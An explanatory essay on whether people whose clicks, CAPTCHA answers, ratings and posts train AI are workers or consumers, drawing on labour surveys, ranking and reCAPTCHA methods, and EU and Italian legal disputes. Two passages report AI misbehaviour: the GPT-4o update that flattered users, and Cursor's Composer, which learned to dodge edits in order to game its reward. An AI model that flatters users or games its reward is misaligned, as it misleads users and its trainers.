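# Who counts as an AI worker: whether users whose data trains AI are workers or consumers

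## Paid AI work, free products and the question of where users belong

An AI worker is a person whose labour helps make or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The term plainly covers engineers who build these systems and people paid to label pictures for them. Users are harder to classify because they use a digital product for their own purposes and receive no money for it. When they use a free search engine, post on a social network or talk to a chatbot, they leave records, and companies use many of those records to build and improve AI. Some writers conclude that users work for these companies without pay, while others regard them as consumers who exchange their data for a useful product.

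The question is older than chatbots, but they made it more pressing. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which software adjusts a model (the mathematical core of the system) to fit a very large set of examples. The philosopher Julian David Jonker, in *Is Data Labor?* (2024), attributes the recent jump in performance partly to the size of these datasets. Among the disputes he lists are lawsuits by authors and the New York Times over the use of their writing, and the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, in which AI replicas were a central concern. The status of ordinary users is much harder to settle, largely because someone looking up a bus timetable has no trade to defend, as the writers and actors did.

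### The paid workforce

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) attributes most of the labour in AI to data workers, who collect, label, check or moderate data for pay. It describes the engineers and researchers who design the models, write the code and run the training as a small fraction of AI's global workforce. The World Economic Forum (2026), drawing on LinkedIn data, reported 1.3 million new roles such as AI engineer, and a few star engineers have had offers worth many millions of dollars.

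The tasks vary widely. According to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, a labeller may outline objects in street scenes for a self-driving system, transcribe speech, or mark the sentiment of a sentence. Content moderators review social media posts and remove violent or hateful ones. Raters judge what a system produces. Kirn Gill II, a rater interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, said that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and Gill ranks the two sets of results. Other workers stand in for the AI, such as the technicians who guide "autonomous" vehicles from hundreds of miles away.

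The big technology companies mostly buy this labour through other firms. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the research organisation SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some are outsourcing firms with offices and supervisors, and others are online platforms that hand out small tasks to people working at home. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux and Tighanimine (2025) traced the trade to 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

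Pay is usually low, with a few exceptions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) questioned 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, although about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. In *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) reports that specialists with doctorates can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour for rare expert tasks, while workers who do general labelling may take home A$6 a day or less. Yang interviewed only ten people in China and Australia, so these figures are better evidence of the range of pay than of typical earnings.

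It also matters who ran each survey. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably favours people with a grievance. By contrast, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) was sponsored by the labelling company Scale AI and is more positive. Of the roughly 900 American annotators it covered, 91% named flexibility as the core reason they do the work. The two findings don't really conflict, because the union's respondents also liked the flexible hours but wanted better pay and conditions as well.

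Nobody knows how many data workers there are. Oxford Economics estimated that American data annotation provided nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs, but the first figure doesn't count individual people. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the makers of the largest models rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but say there is too little public data for an exact figure. GIZ refers to millions across AI as a whole. UN News (2026) puts the number in India alone in the tens of thousands. These estimates cover different groups of people, which must explain much of the variation.

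### Free products and the slogan about them

Users have a different arrangement, in which a company offers search, storage or a social network without charging money and in exchange records what people do with it, including their clicks, searches, viewing time and location. These records are called behavioural data. Jonker describes three uses for them. The company can improve the service so that people keep coming back, target advertisements at them, or sell the data. The arrangement is called the gift-economy business model here, after a phrase that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) put in quotation marks in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Daniel Kluttz have a theory of it.

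The word "exchange" may overstate how deliberate users' choices are. Some users knowingly trade data for a service. Others, as Jonker points out, don't know they are doing so, or would rather not but see no realistic alternative. Leaving can be difficult. A social network is useful because other people are on it, and an email account gets harder to abandon with every year of use.

A popular slogan sums up the discontent: the user is the product, not the customer. Jonker found it hard to attribute. The journalist Jake Tapper probably made it popular with a tweet that credited the security expert Bruce Schneier, but the idea goes back at least to Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman's short film *Television Delivers People* (1973), in which sentences about television roll up a blue screen for six minutes over background music. The viewer reads "You are the product of t.v." and then "You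 are delivered to the advertiser who is the customer." Serra took the sentences from television conferences, according to the video art distributor EAI's page on *Television Delivers People*. He and Schoolman then bought airtime on stations in Chicago and Amarillo, Texas, to broadcast the film, according to the New York museum MoMA's label for *Television Delivers People* (2025).

The slogan that users are the product fits the internet less precisely than it fit television. In 1973 television sold viewers' attention, and watching did nothing to improve the broadcast. A search engine also sells its users' attention, but it can use their clicks to improve its service. "Product" is an odd word for people who contribute in this way. It classes them as goods and so leaves out the two roles in dispute, worker and consumer.

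### Six cases

Six people will come up again and again, because the arguments sort them differently.

- The image labeller draws boxes around cars and pedestrians for a company that trains driving software, and gets money for it.
- The rideshare driver earns fares by carrying passengers. The app records the trips, and the company also uses those records to train a model. (Uber has begun to offer some drivers separate paid tasks, such as recording voice samples or labelling data, as GIZ describes. The case here concerns only the trips.)
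- The CAPTCHA solver wants to get into a website and first has to pass a test meant to keep automated programs out, for instance by picking every square with a traffic light in it. Some versions keep the answers as image labels.
- The chatbot user asks a question, gets two answers side by side and clicks on the better one.
- The searcher types a query, looks down the results and clicks on one. The record of this is by-product data, since the searcher is only trying to find something out.
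- The poster puts photos or text online for friends or strangers to see, and a company later trains a model on them.

Only the image labeller is paid for the data itself. The driver is paid for something else, and the other four are not paid. Yet the CAPTCHA solver and the image labeller both pick out objects in pictures, and the chatbot user makes the same kind of judgement that Gill makes for a wage. Classifying these people by activity would group them together, while classifying them by pay or by the purpose they had in mind would separate them.

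Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count rideshare drivers as AI workers but not people who use search engines, so on their view being an AI worker can't depend on intending to make AI.

### Four ideas that the dispute runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between four ideas without saying so: work, labour as an input to production, employment, and exploitation. Any of the six people might fall under one of these but not another.

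Jonker argues that when people call something work, they mean that it is important and takes effort, so that it has a claim on the person's time and deserves pay or at least thanks. His example is a professor who looks something up for a paper. She is working for her university, but he thinks most people would say she is not also working for the search engine that records her query.

In the textbook economic account, firms combine labour with land and capital to make goods and services. Whether an activity counts as labour depends on the part it plays in that process, not on whether it feels like work. The professor's query might therefore count after all, but contributing to production isn't enough to make something labour, so it might also count as something else. Jonker sets out two rival proposals, that user data is a commodity, as in the saying that data is the new oil, or that it is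 capital, which users invest and should earn a return on.

Many people who work for a living don't have the legal status of employees. About a fifth of the American data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey were independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or workers' compensation insurance. Yang's interviewees had no formal contracts, and the platforms that paid them classified them as "users". We can't use these classifications to decide who is an AI worker, because they would exclude some image labellers along with the searchers.

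Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. GIZ accuses the firms at the top of the data supply chain of exploiting workers in poorer countries, who bear the risks while the firms keep the profits. But whether people are exploited is a separate question from whether they work. An AI researcher on a huge salary works and is hardly exploited, while a lender can exploit a borrower who does no work for him. So showing that users get a bad deal wouldn't make them workers. They could also be workers without getting a bad deal, since free search and email are worth something to them.

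### What hangs on the answer

Whether users are workers or consumers matters most obviously for pay. Access to the product is simply what consumers came for, but if users are workers, it starts to look like payment in kind, and one can ask whether it is enough.

Legal protection is the second, and it has recently changed for paid workers. On 12 June 2026 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty applies to platform workers whether or not they are employees. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) adds that states must determine a worker's status from the facts of the daily work, not from the contract alone. That should help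 an image labeller whose contract calls her a "user". It does little for the searcher, because the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention* (2026) defines the platforms it covers as ones that organise work "for remuneration or payment".

Counting users as workers would also change official statistics. Statisticians use a production boundary to separate the activities they count as production from those they don't. Moving it to include searching and posting would add an enormous number of people to the AI workforce. Even paid online work is hard to count. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers worldwide, only some of whom are data workers.

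Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied 25 collective actions over AI reported between 2010 and 2020, ten of which were protests against particular corporate contracts. The workers gave three kinds of reason why they should have a say in how companies build AI: the system affected them, they had a right to some control over what their labour produced, or they had close knowledge of the system. Someone using a search engine could also give the first reason, but could give the second only if their clicks count as labour.

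There are four competing positions on whether users whose data trains AI are workers or consumers. The first is that they are consumers, not AI workers, because they receive a product in return for their data. The second is that they are unpaid workers, because their activity creates value for companies that don't pay them for it. The third is that law and policy should treat users' data as labour, with pay or labour-style protection, whether or not using a product is work in the everyday sense. The fourth is that the question should be whether companies take the data from users or users give it to them, not whether using a product is like having a job.

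## How ordinary use becomes training data

All four positions depend on assumptions about what users do and what companies do with the results, and both vary a lot between products. For example, a chatbot user can choose whether to rate an answer, while someone who posted online may have written the text years before anyone trained a model on it.

### Clicks and accepted suggestions

To train a search engine to rank pages well, its makers need examples of good rankings. They can pay experts to judge results, which is expensive, or ask users, who rarely answer. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims proposed using clicks instead, which a company can record cheaply and in huge numbers. In his setup, each link on the results page led to a server that logged the click and then forwarded the user to the page, so users didn't have to do anything extra.

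A click is hard to interpret because it shows only that a page looked better than the others the user noticed, and most people look at roughly the first ten. Joachims cites data from three ranking methods tried on a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages. People judged the methods to differ substantially in quality, but the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, at 6.0 to 6.3.

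Joachims therefore reads clicks as comparisons, in which a clicked result is preferred to every unclicked result above it. Suppose a user skips results 1 and 2 and clicks result 3. If they read from the top, they saw the first two, so the company can infer that they prefer result 3 to both. It can't infer anything about result 4, which the user may never have seen. A user who clicks 1, 3 and 7 supplies five preferences (3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6).

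Under this rule, someone who clicks the top result and leaves satisfied contributes no training data, because there is no higher result to compare it with. The company learns only from searchers who pass over a higher result and click a lower one.

The training software then gives every page a score for the query. It measures features of the page, such as how many words it shares with the query, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. Training means finding weights that put the preferred page of each pair ahead. Usually no set of weights satisfies every pair, since clicks are noisy, so Joachims looks for the best compromise:

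$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot w + C \sum \xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x \ge w \cdot y + 1 - \xi \ \text{ for each pair}$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, *x* holds the features of the preferred page and *y* those of the page the user passed over. Each pair has a shortfall ξ, which can't be negative and measures how badly the weights miss that preference. The constant *C* sets how heavily misses count relative to keeping the weights small. After a couple of hundred training examples, the method gave one group of users better results than Google did in 2002.

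In September 2025 a US federal court ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualifying competitors, including which links users click and how long they hover over them. The court called such data the "raw material that Google uses to improve search services", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

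Coding assistants can learn in a very similar way. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain how the company trains the model on these choices through reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

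$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing nothing unless the chance is above 25%.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect users' responses to it. The model trained on these responses made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jackson and colleagues write that most other companies train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers. Programmers who only want to finish their code are thus supplying judgements that other companies pay for.

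Some recorded rejections don't reflect a judgement, though. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who has stopped to think or left the desk still produces a training example.

Cursor now also trains Composer, its model for longer tasks, on users' responses, and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026). Engineers have to decide how to turn the responses into rewards before the model can learn from them, and they can get this wrong. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed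 the drop in edits and changed the reward.

### CAPTCHAs

Solving a CAPTCHA is much closer to paid labelling. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that got website visitors to transcribe old books and newspapers. Text-recognition software failed on about 20% of the words in faded older texts, and professional transcribers cost too much for most documents. People were already typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, by the team's estimate, so the team used words from the scans as CAPTCHAs.

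The obvious difficulty is that a word makes a poor test if nobody knows the right answer. The team got round this by showing two words at once:

1. Two reading programs process the scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or produce something that isn't in the dictionary, the system sends it to website visitors as an unknown word.
2. The visitor sees it beside a control word, whose answer the system already has. The two appear in random order, so the visitor can't easily tell which one is the test and has to try at both.
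3. A visitor who gets the control word right passes as human, and the system keeps their other answer as a guess.
4. Each human guess is worth one vote and each program's guess half a vote. A spelling wins once it has at least 2.5 votes.

Two people who agree with each other and with one of the programs are therefore enough to settle a word (1 + 1 + 0.5). The first three people also settle it if they all give the same answer and neither program does. That word can then serve as a control word for somebody else. About two-thirds of the words needed only two people.

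On 50 old newspaper articles, the system got 99.1% of words right, against 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. That meets the accuracy that transcription services guarantee when two professionals type the same text and someone checks the differences. Users deciphered more than 440 million words in the first year. By then, matching their daily output would have taken more than 1,500 paid typists working 40 hours a week.

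It's less clear that users gave anything up. A reCAPTCHA took about 13 seconds to solve, no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA, and the website would have required a test anyway. Von Ahn and colleagues also found many blog posts praising the system and thought some people accepted it more readily because they were helping to digitise books.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. It then added house numbers from Street View photographs and used users' answers to make Google Maps more precise, as SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm* (2014) reported. Later versions asked users to pick out objects in pictures, an extension that von Ahn and colleagues had suggested in 2008.

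Whether Google trained AI on the picture answers is disputed. *Creation of Value*, an undated copy of what appears to be Google's own description, presents reCAPTCHA as a source of human-labelled images for training machine learning systems. The software company WingArc quotes a matching line from Google's reCAPTCHA site. But in 2024 a Google spokesperson told the news site The Register that the pictures were all labelled beforehand and that users' input played no role in labelling them, according to *Forget security*, a forum post that reproduces the statement. Both accounts could be true if Google changed its practice, although neither gives a date for a change. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, assumes that their answers did become labelled data. (An earlier class action over the unpaid solving failed, as the Consumer Action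 Taskforce's *ReCAPTCHA* notes.)

Google's present terms are narrower than its old description. *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) says that from 2 April 2026 the company uses the data only as necessary to provide and maintain reCAPTCHA and keep its security effective. That probably still lets Google learn from users how to catch bots, but it seems to rule out training a driving system on their answers. By contrast, hCaptcha, a rival, tells prospective clients in *How much is Google’s bot detection really worth?* that its customers "need human training data". Whether a CAPTCHA solver is labelling images for AI therefore depends on which company made the puzzle and when.

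Google also has an Image Labeler, where it asks people to check picture labels after telling them it uses their answers to train models. The task is similar to the traffic-light puzzle, but nobody has to do it to access a website.

### Ratings and votes

Chatbot developers ask users for explicit feedback, meaning ratings, votes or corrections given on purpose. Users usually click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and sometimes choose between two answers. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, show answers from two unnamed models and rank models by users' votes.

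Each vote concerns only two answers, so something has to combine them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a score *s* and sets the probability that one beats another according to the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. With a gap of 0.4, voters should prefer the higher-scoring competitor about 60% of the time. The model also predicts the results of contests that nobody has held. If A is 0.4 above B and B is 0.4 above C, then A is 0.8 above C and should beat it about 69% of the time.

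Software can find the scores by starting with guesses and correcting them after each vote. It raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the result, so more surprising results cause larger corrections. If the favourite has a predicted 60% chance of winning, its win counts for 0.4 and an upset counts for 0.6. If the favourite does win six votes in ten, the corrections cancel out (6 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.6) and the scores settle.

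A voting site gives each AI model one score. A company that wants to train a chatbot can instead score individual answers and train a second model to predict the scores of answers nobody has voted on. Those predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so one person's vote can affect the chatbot's replies to questions that person never asked.

User feedback can also make a chatbot worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting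 flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the reward based on users' clicks.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

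*Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) claims that user feedback, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, saves companies millions on checks that paid workers would otherwise do. The paper gives no source for the amount, but this feedback does overlap with the work of paid raters. Users still seem an imperfect substitute, because a thumbs-up mostly records that somebody liked an answer, whereas a company can instruct paid raters to mark down flattery.

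### Posts and conversations

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns largely by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a passage. Software compares each prediction with what the author wrote and adjusts the model slightly. The author's text supplies the correct answers, so the company can train on it without anyone rating or labelling it. A few paragraphs on how to fix a bicycle brake provide hundreds of training examples.

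Companies collect much of this text from the open web. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, give the example of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that AI firms have used to train models. They point out that a post on Reddit first helps Reddit, by attracting readers and advertising, and can then help other companies build their products. Unlike a searcher, who deals with the company that records the clicks, a poster may never have had an account with the company that trains on the post. Deleting the post doesn't delete copies that others have made.

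The company that runs an AI assistant receives users' conversations directly, so its terms can determine what happens to them. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, changed its terms for the Copilot assistant from 24 April 2026. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it trains its models on what people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans type, what Copilot replies and the surrounding code, unless they opt out. GitHub also lists file names, comments, explicit feedback through thumbs ratings, and behaviour such as navigation patterns and whether the user accepted or modified an output.

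GitHub trains on users' data by default. Users can opt out in the privacy settings without losing any features, and GitHub kept the choice of anyone who had already refused to let it collect data for product improvements. It doesn't train on stored private projects, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while the user is working, unless the user opts out. GitHub thanks those who "choose to help", though the default also includes people who never opened the settings page. It says its approach matches established industry practice.

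Under these terms, Pro and Pro+ subscribers supply data by default in addition to paying, not in place of it, while Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub first trained on data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, much of it presumably produced on paid time, and found that people then accepted more of the model's suggestions. Subscribers who write code with Copilot at home now supply the same kind of data.

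### The routes compared

Li and colleagues propose six questions for telling such activities apart. Three of these are whether people know that a company is capturing their data, whether they know what the data is for, and how easily someone else could replace them. The table adapts those three and adds questions about intention and refusal.

The last column needs some care, because a paid person can often do the task without producing the same information. An expert can rate search results, for example, but can't know what a particular searcher hoped to find. Companies can have people write model answers for a chatbot, and OpenAI uses some such answers, but no company could commission a replacement for the whole web.

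| Route | Does the user know? | Does the user intend to supply data? | Can the user refuse? | Could a paid person do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and accepted suggestions | Often aware of being recorded, less often of the training | No, they want a page or finished code | Depends on the product; Copilot has an opt-out | Partly; experts can judge results, at a higher cost and without knowing what the user wanted |
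| CAPTCHAs | Some did with the early word puzzles; with pictures it is hard to tell | Mostly no, they want to get into the website | Only by giving up on the website | Yes, typists and image labellers do the same task |
| Ratings and votes | They know they are giving feedback, but perhaps not that it trains a model | They intend to judge the answer, and some want to improve the product | Yes, by ignoring the buttons | Largely, though paid raters can't report what users themselves like |
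| Posts and conversations | Often not for posts; for conversations, if they read the terms | No, they are writing to other people or asking for help | Hardly for posts that others have copied; Copilot users can opt out | For small sets of examples, but not for text on the scale of the web |

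## The view that users are consumers and not AI workers

Paid people could do at least part of what users do, so excluding users from the AI workforce requires a reason other than the activity itself. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan base their definition on the person's relationship with an organisation. An AI worker must be an employee or contractor of an institution that makes or uses AI systems, such as a company, university or non-profit. They divide these workers into "designers" and "trainers". Designers create AI technology, apply it or build the infrastructure around it. Trainers feed data into a system, supply human labour where the system would otherwise fail, or do work that an AI system controls.

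Nedzhvetskaya and Tan mention users only in a footnote, where they class them as consumers. These users turn to a product such as a search engine to get something done and supply behavioural data along the way. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that such users are "reimbursed solely through access to a product" and don't count them as AI workers "despite the tremendous value they create". The footnote cites Fourcade and Kluttz, who call some user activity labour, but it doesn't explain why receiving access instead of money should disqualify anyone. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan kept it unchanged in the peer-reviewed version of 2024.

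### What the definition is for

The chapter is about what happens when people inside an organisation think its AI is doing harm. A worker or an in-house ethicist identifies the harm, and management decides how to respond. Workers who think management got it wrong may then petition, strike or sue. Defining AI workers by employment makes sense for this purpose, since someone using a search engine has no manager to report a harm to and no employer who might retaliate.

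The same choice determined which protests the study could include. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for terms such as "strike" and "petition" within 25 words of terms such as "employee" and "worker", and included only protests in which at least two employees took part. One of their 25 cases is a 2018 petition asking Microsoft to cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 300,000 people signed it, including 500 employees, and the chapter gives its size as 500. Many of the other signatories presumably used Microsoft products. The absence of users from the 25 cases is therefore no evidence that users don't protest about AI.

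### Whether users could make the workers' claims

If users could make none of the three claims that workers made when they demanded a say, that would support excluding them.

The easiest claim for users to make is that they are subject to a system. Chinese food delivery riders, who held 45 strikes in 2019, showed that their apps advised them to ride against traffic on one-way streets to deliver on time. A chatbot user who gets dangerous medical advice has a similar complaint, but so does a pedestrian who is hit by one of those riders and may never have opened the app. Being subject to a system gives people a reason to want a say in it, but it isn't evidence that they work for anyone. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, trainers are more likely than designers to rely on this claim, so the paid workers who most resemble users often make a claim that doesn't depend on their labour.

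Control over the product of one's labour is a harder case for this view. When Microsoft employees opposed their company's bid for a US military computing contract in 2018, they urged people across the industry to ask "how your work will be used". The poster can ask nearly the same question about an essay or a photograph that a company has trained on. The searcher has less of a product to ask about, because a click becomes useful only when the company compares it with the results the searcher passed over. Still, we can't reject the searcher's claim by saying that clicking isn't labour, because that is the point in dispute.

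People can know a system well without being employed to work on it. In 1986 fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists warned President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would contain too many errors to run responsibly. They relied largely on their general expertise in software. Users rarely have that expertise, though they may know well how a product behaves. The delivery riders also saw their algorithm only from outside, but they still spotted the dangerous routes.

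Users' knowledge has limits, however. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering chatbot update before its release seemed to like it. A user sees only their own conversations, so they can't easily tell whether a chatbot is flattering everyone else too. On balance, users have a weaker version of the workers' case for a say, but not one weak enough to justify a sharp line between the two groups.

### The case for calling users consumers

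A better argument starts from what users are trying to do. Someone looking up a bus timetable decides whether to search, what to type and when to stop. They owe the search engine no particular number of queries, and if they never return they haven't let anyone down. They also get something they wanted. (Economists have tried to measure how much such free services are worth to people.)

If the search company no longer wanted its users' data but kept the site running, the person would still use it to look up the bus. The image labeller would have no reason to keep labelling if the company that hires them no longer wanted labelled pictures. This seems to me the most important difference between the two, and it doesn't depend on how much the data is worth or whether anybody signed an employment contract.

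The freedom to stop is less helpful for telling users from workers, because labellers on online platforms can often log off when they like, while users may find it hard to leave. In *Free*, a paper on the costs of zero-price internet services, Hoofnagle and Whittington (2014) argue that consumers can't exit these arrangements and that the resulting lock-in protects companies from competition. That is a serious complaint, but it doesn't turn consumers into workers, just as dreading the move to another bank doesn't make a customer the bank's employee.

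### Data as the price of a service

Many people who regard users as consumers also think that a free account is a purchase made with data instead of money. Hoofnagle and Whittington defend a version of this view using transaction cost economics, which studies the costs of making a deal, checking that the other side keeps to it, and getting out of it. These costs may be large for someone who joins a free service, even though the price is zero.

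Whether users are even consumers has been legally disputed. Hoofnagle and Whittington criticise a court for holding that users of free services are not consumers under California's consumer protection law. If other courts followed that ruling, and these users didn't count as workers either, they would have neither consumer nor worker protections.

EU law treats these users as consumers. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers contracts in which a consumer supplies personal data to a company instead of paying, and gives the consumer remedies if the service is faulty. It does not apply where the company uses the data only to provide the service or to meet legal requirements. Although the directive protects people who supply data, its preamble states that personal data is not a commodity.

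A pending case about Facebook could take the idea further. A German federation of consumer organisations sued over Facebook's registration page, which stated in February 2015 that the site "is and remains free". German courts dismissed the action because users paid no money, and on appeal the country's Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the EU's highest court. On 19 November 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises that court, proposed that giving personal data and consenting to its commercial use is a form of payment. One of her reasons, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), is that the data has economic value to Facebook, which uses it to earn advertising revenue. Under her proposal, companies could still offer such deals but couldn't call them free. Her opinion doesn't bind the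 judges, who have yet to rule.

Some economists reject the barter reading. Somebody must bear the cost of a free service, but it doesn't have to be the user. Commercial radio listeners, for example, get programmes that advertisers pay for. Raskovich and Yun (2022), in *Zero-Price Platform Services*, argue that who pays is an empirical question and that a zero price doesn't prove that consumers pay in privacy or data. If they are right, users of a free product are still consumers, even when they don't pay with their data.

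In barter, each side both buys and sells, which supporters of the barter view tend to overlook. If a plumber mends a baker's tap in return for bread, we can describe the bread as the plumber's pay or the repair as the price of the bread. Similarly, the user's data might be the price of an account, or the account might be the user's pay for data. Calling the arrangement barter doesn't establish which description is right, or even whether the user is selling labour or goods.

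### Italy's tax claims

The Italian tax authorities argue that registering for a free account is barter, because the user hands over data and receives membership in exchange. They treat this as a sale by the platform, and argue that Meta, LinkedIn and X therefore owe value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect from customers. In 2023 Milan prosecutors used a model to calculate that Meta owed €220 million for 2021, according to a Reuters story carried by Fortune (2023). The claims have since reached €887.6 million against Meta, €140 million against LinkedIn and €12.5 million against X, according to the law firm Ashurst's *The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on “Free” Tech services*. Because the accounts have no price, the authorities want to base the tax on what the companies spend to provide them.

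Even if Italy won, users would not become workers, because the authorities treat the data as intangible goods that users swap for a service. Someone who swaps goods, such as a bicycle for a guitar, has sold something but hasn't worked for the other person.

European guidance mostly favours the companies. The EU VAT Committee's non-binding *Guidelines resulting from the 111th meeting of 30 November 2018* (2019) record unanimous agreement on two points. The first is that people who let a company use their data are not carrying out an economic activity unless they use resources similar to those of a producer or trader. That exception might cover someone who makes videos for a living, but probably not someone using a search engine. The second is that a free service is not taxable if every user gets it on the same conditions, regardless of the quantity or quality of the data they provide, because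 there is then no "direct link" between the data and the service.

Italy then asked about platforms that adjust their service to users' privacy settings. The European Commission replied in a November 2025 working paper and asked the committee for its opinion. VATupdate's *EU VAT Committee WP 1118* (2025) summarises the Commission's view. If users don't change the settings and the service is free, there is no direct link and no tax. If a user restricts their data and gets a reduced service, a link may exist, but the tax authority has to examine the facts and will find the exchange hard to value. A paid subscription is clearly taxable. However, Ashurst point out that the subscription price may not show what the data is worth, because people might be paying only to avoid advertisements. Features can also disappear for technical reasons, for instance when an app can't recommend nearby restaurants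 without the user's location.

Meta, X and LinkedIn all appealed Italy's tax claims in July 2025. Knobloch's *Meta, X and LinkedIn defend themselves against Italy's tax demands* cites a Reuters report that Italy had settled every previous claim of this kind with a technology company. Meta "strongly disagrees" that it owes the tax, and a full trial could take up to ten years, according to TechRepublic's *Meta 'Strongly Disagrees' That It Owes Italy $1.03B in Taxes*. In April 2026, GGI Global Alliance's *Taxable Barter-like Transactions Involving IT User Data* still described the proceedings as ongoing.

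By the committee's reasoning, it's hard to see Copilot training data as something users give in exchange for the product, because GitHub lets them refuse to have their data used for training without losing any features. As Medina describes it, Facebook in 2015 was different because people had to allow commercial use of their data to get an account.

### Pay in kind and unpaid work

One objection to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan is that payment in kind is still payment. A farmhand who gets meals and a bed instead of wages is just as much a worker as one who gets cash. If, as they write in the footnote, access to a product reimburses users for their data, then receiving only access doesn't stop users from being workers.

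Defenders of the consumer view can reply fairly well that access doesn't look like a wage for clicks. The farmhand loses the bed if he stops working, but users usually keep their access however little useful data they supply. Under the method Joachims proposed for learning from clicks, a searcher who always finds the answer in the top result contributes no training data, and the search engine serves them just as well as anyone else.

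But if access isn't payment for the data, users supply it for nothing, and work can be unpaid. Cooking for one's family is one example. Another, described by the Social Science Research Council, is the unpaid "homework" that an app sets for some AI-supervised delivery drivers outside working hours after recording their mistakes. Drivers have reported that ignoring it can get them fired. Writers who want to treat data creation as labour apply the term "work" more widely. In a summary of their research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they write that "we all act as data workers" when we give technology companies content, personal information and behavioural traces.

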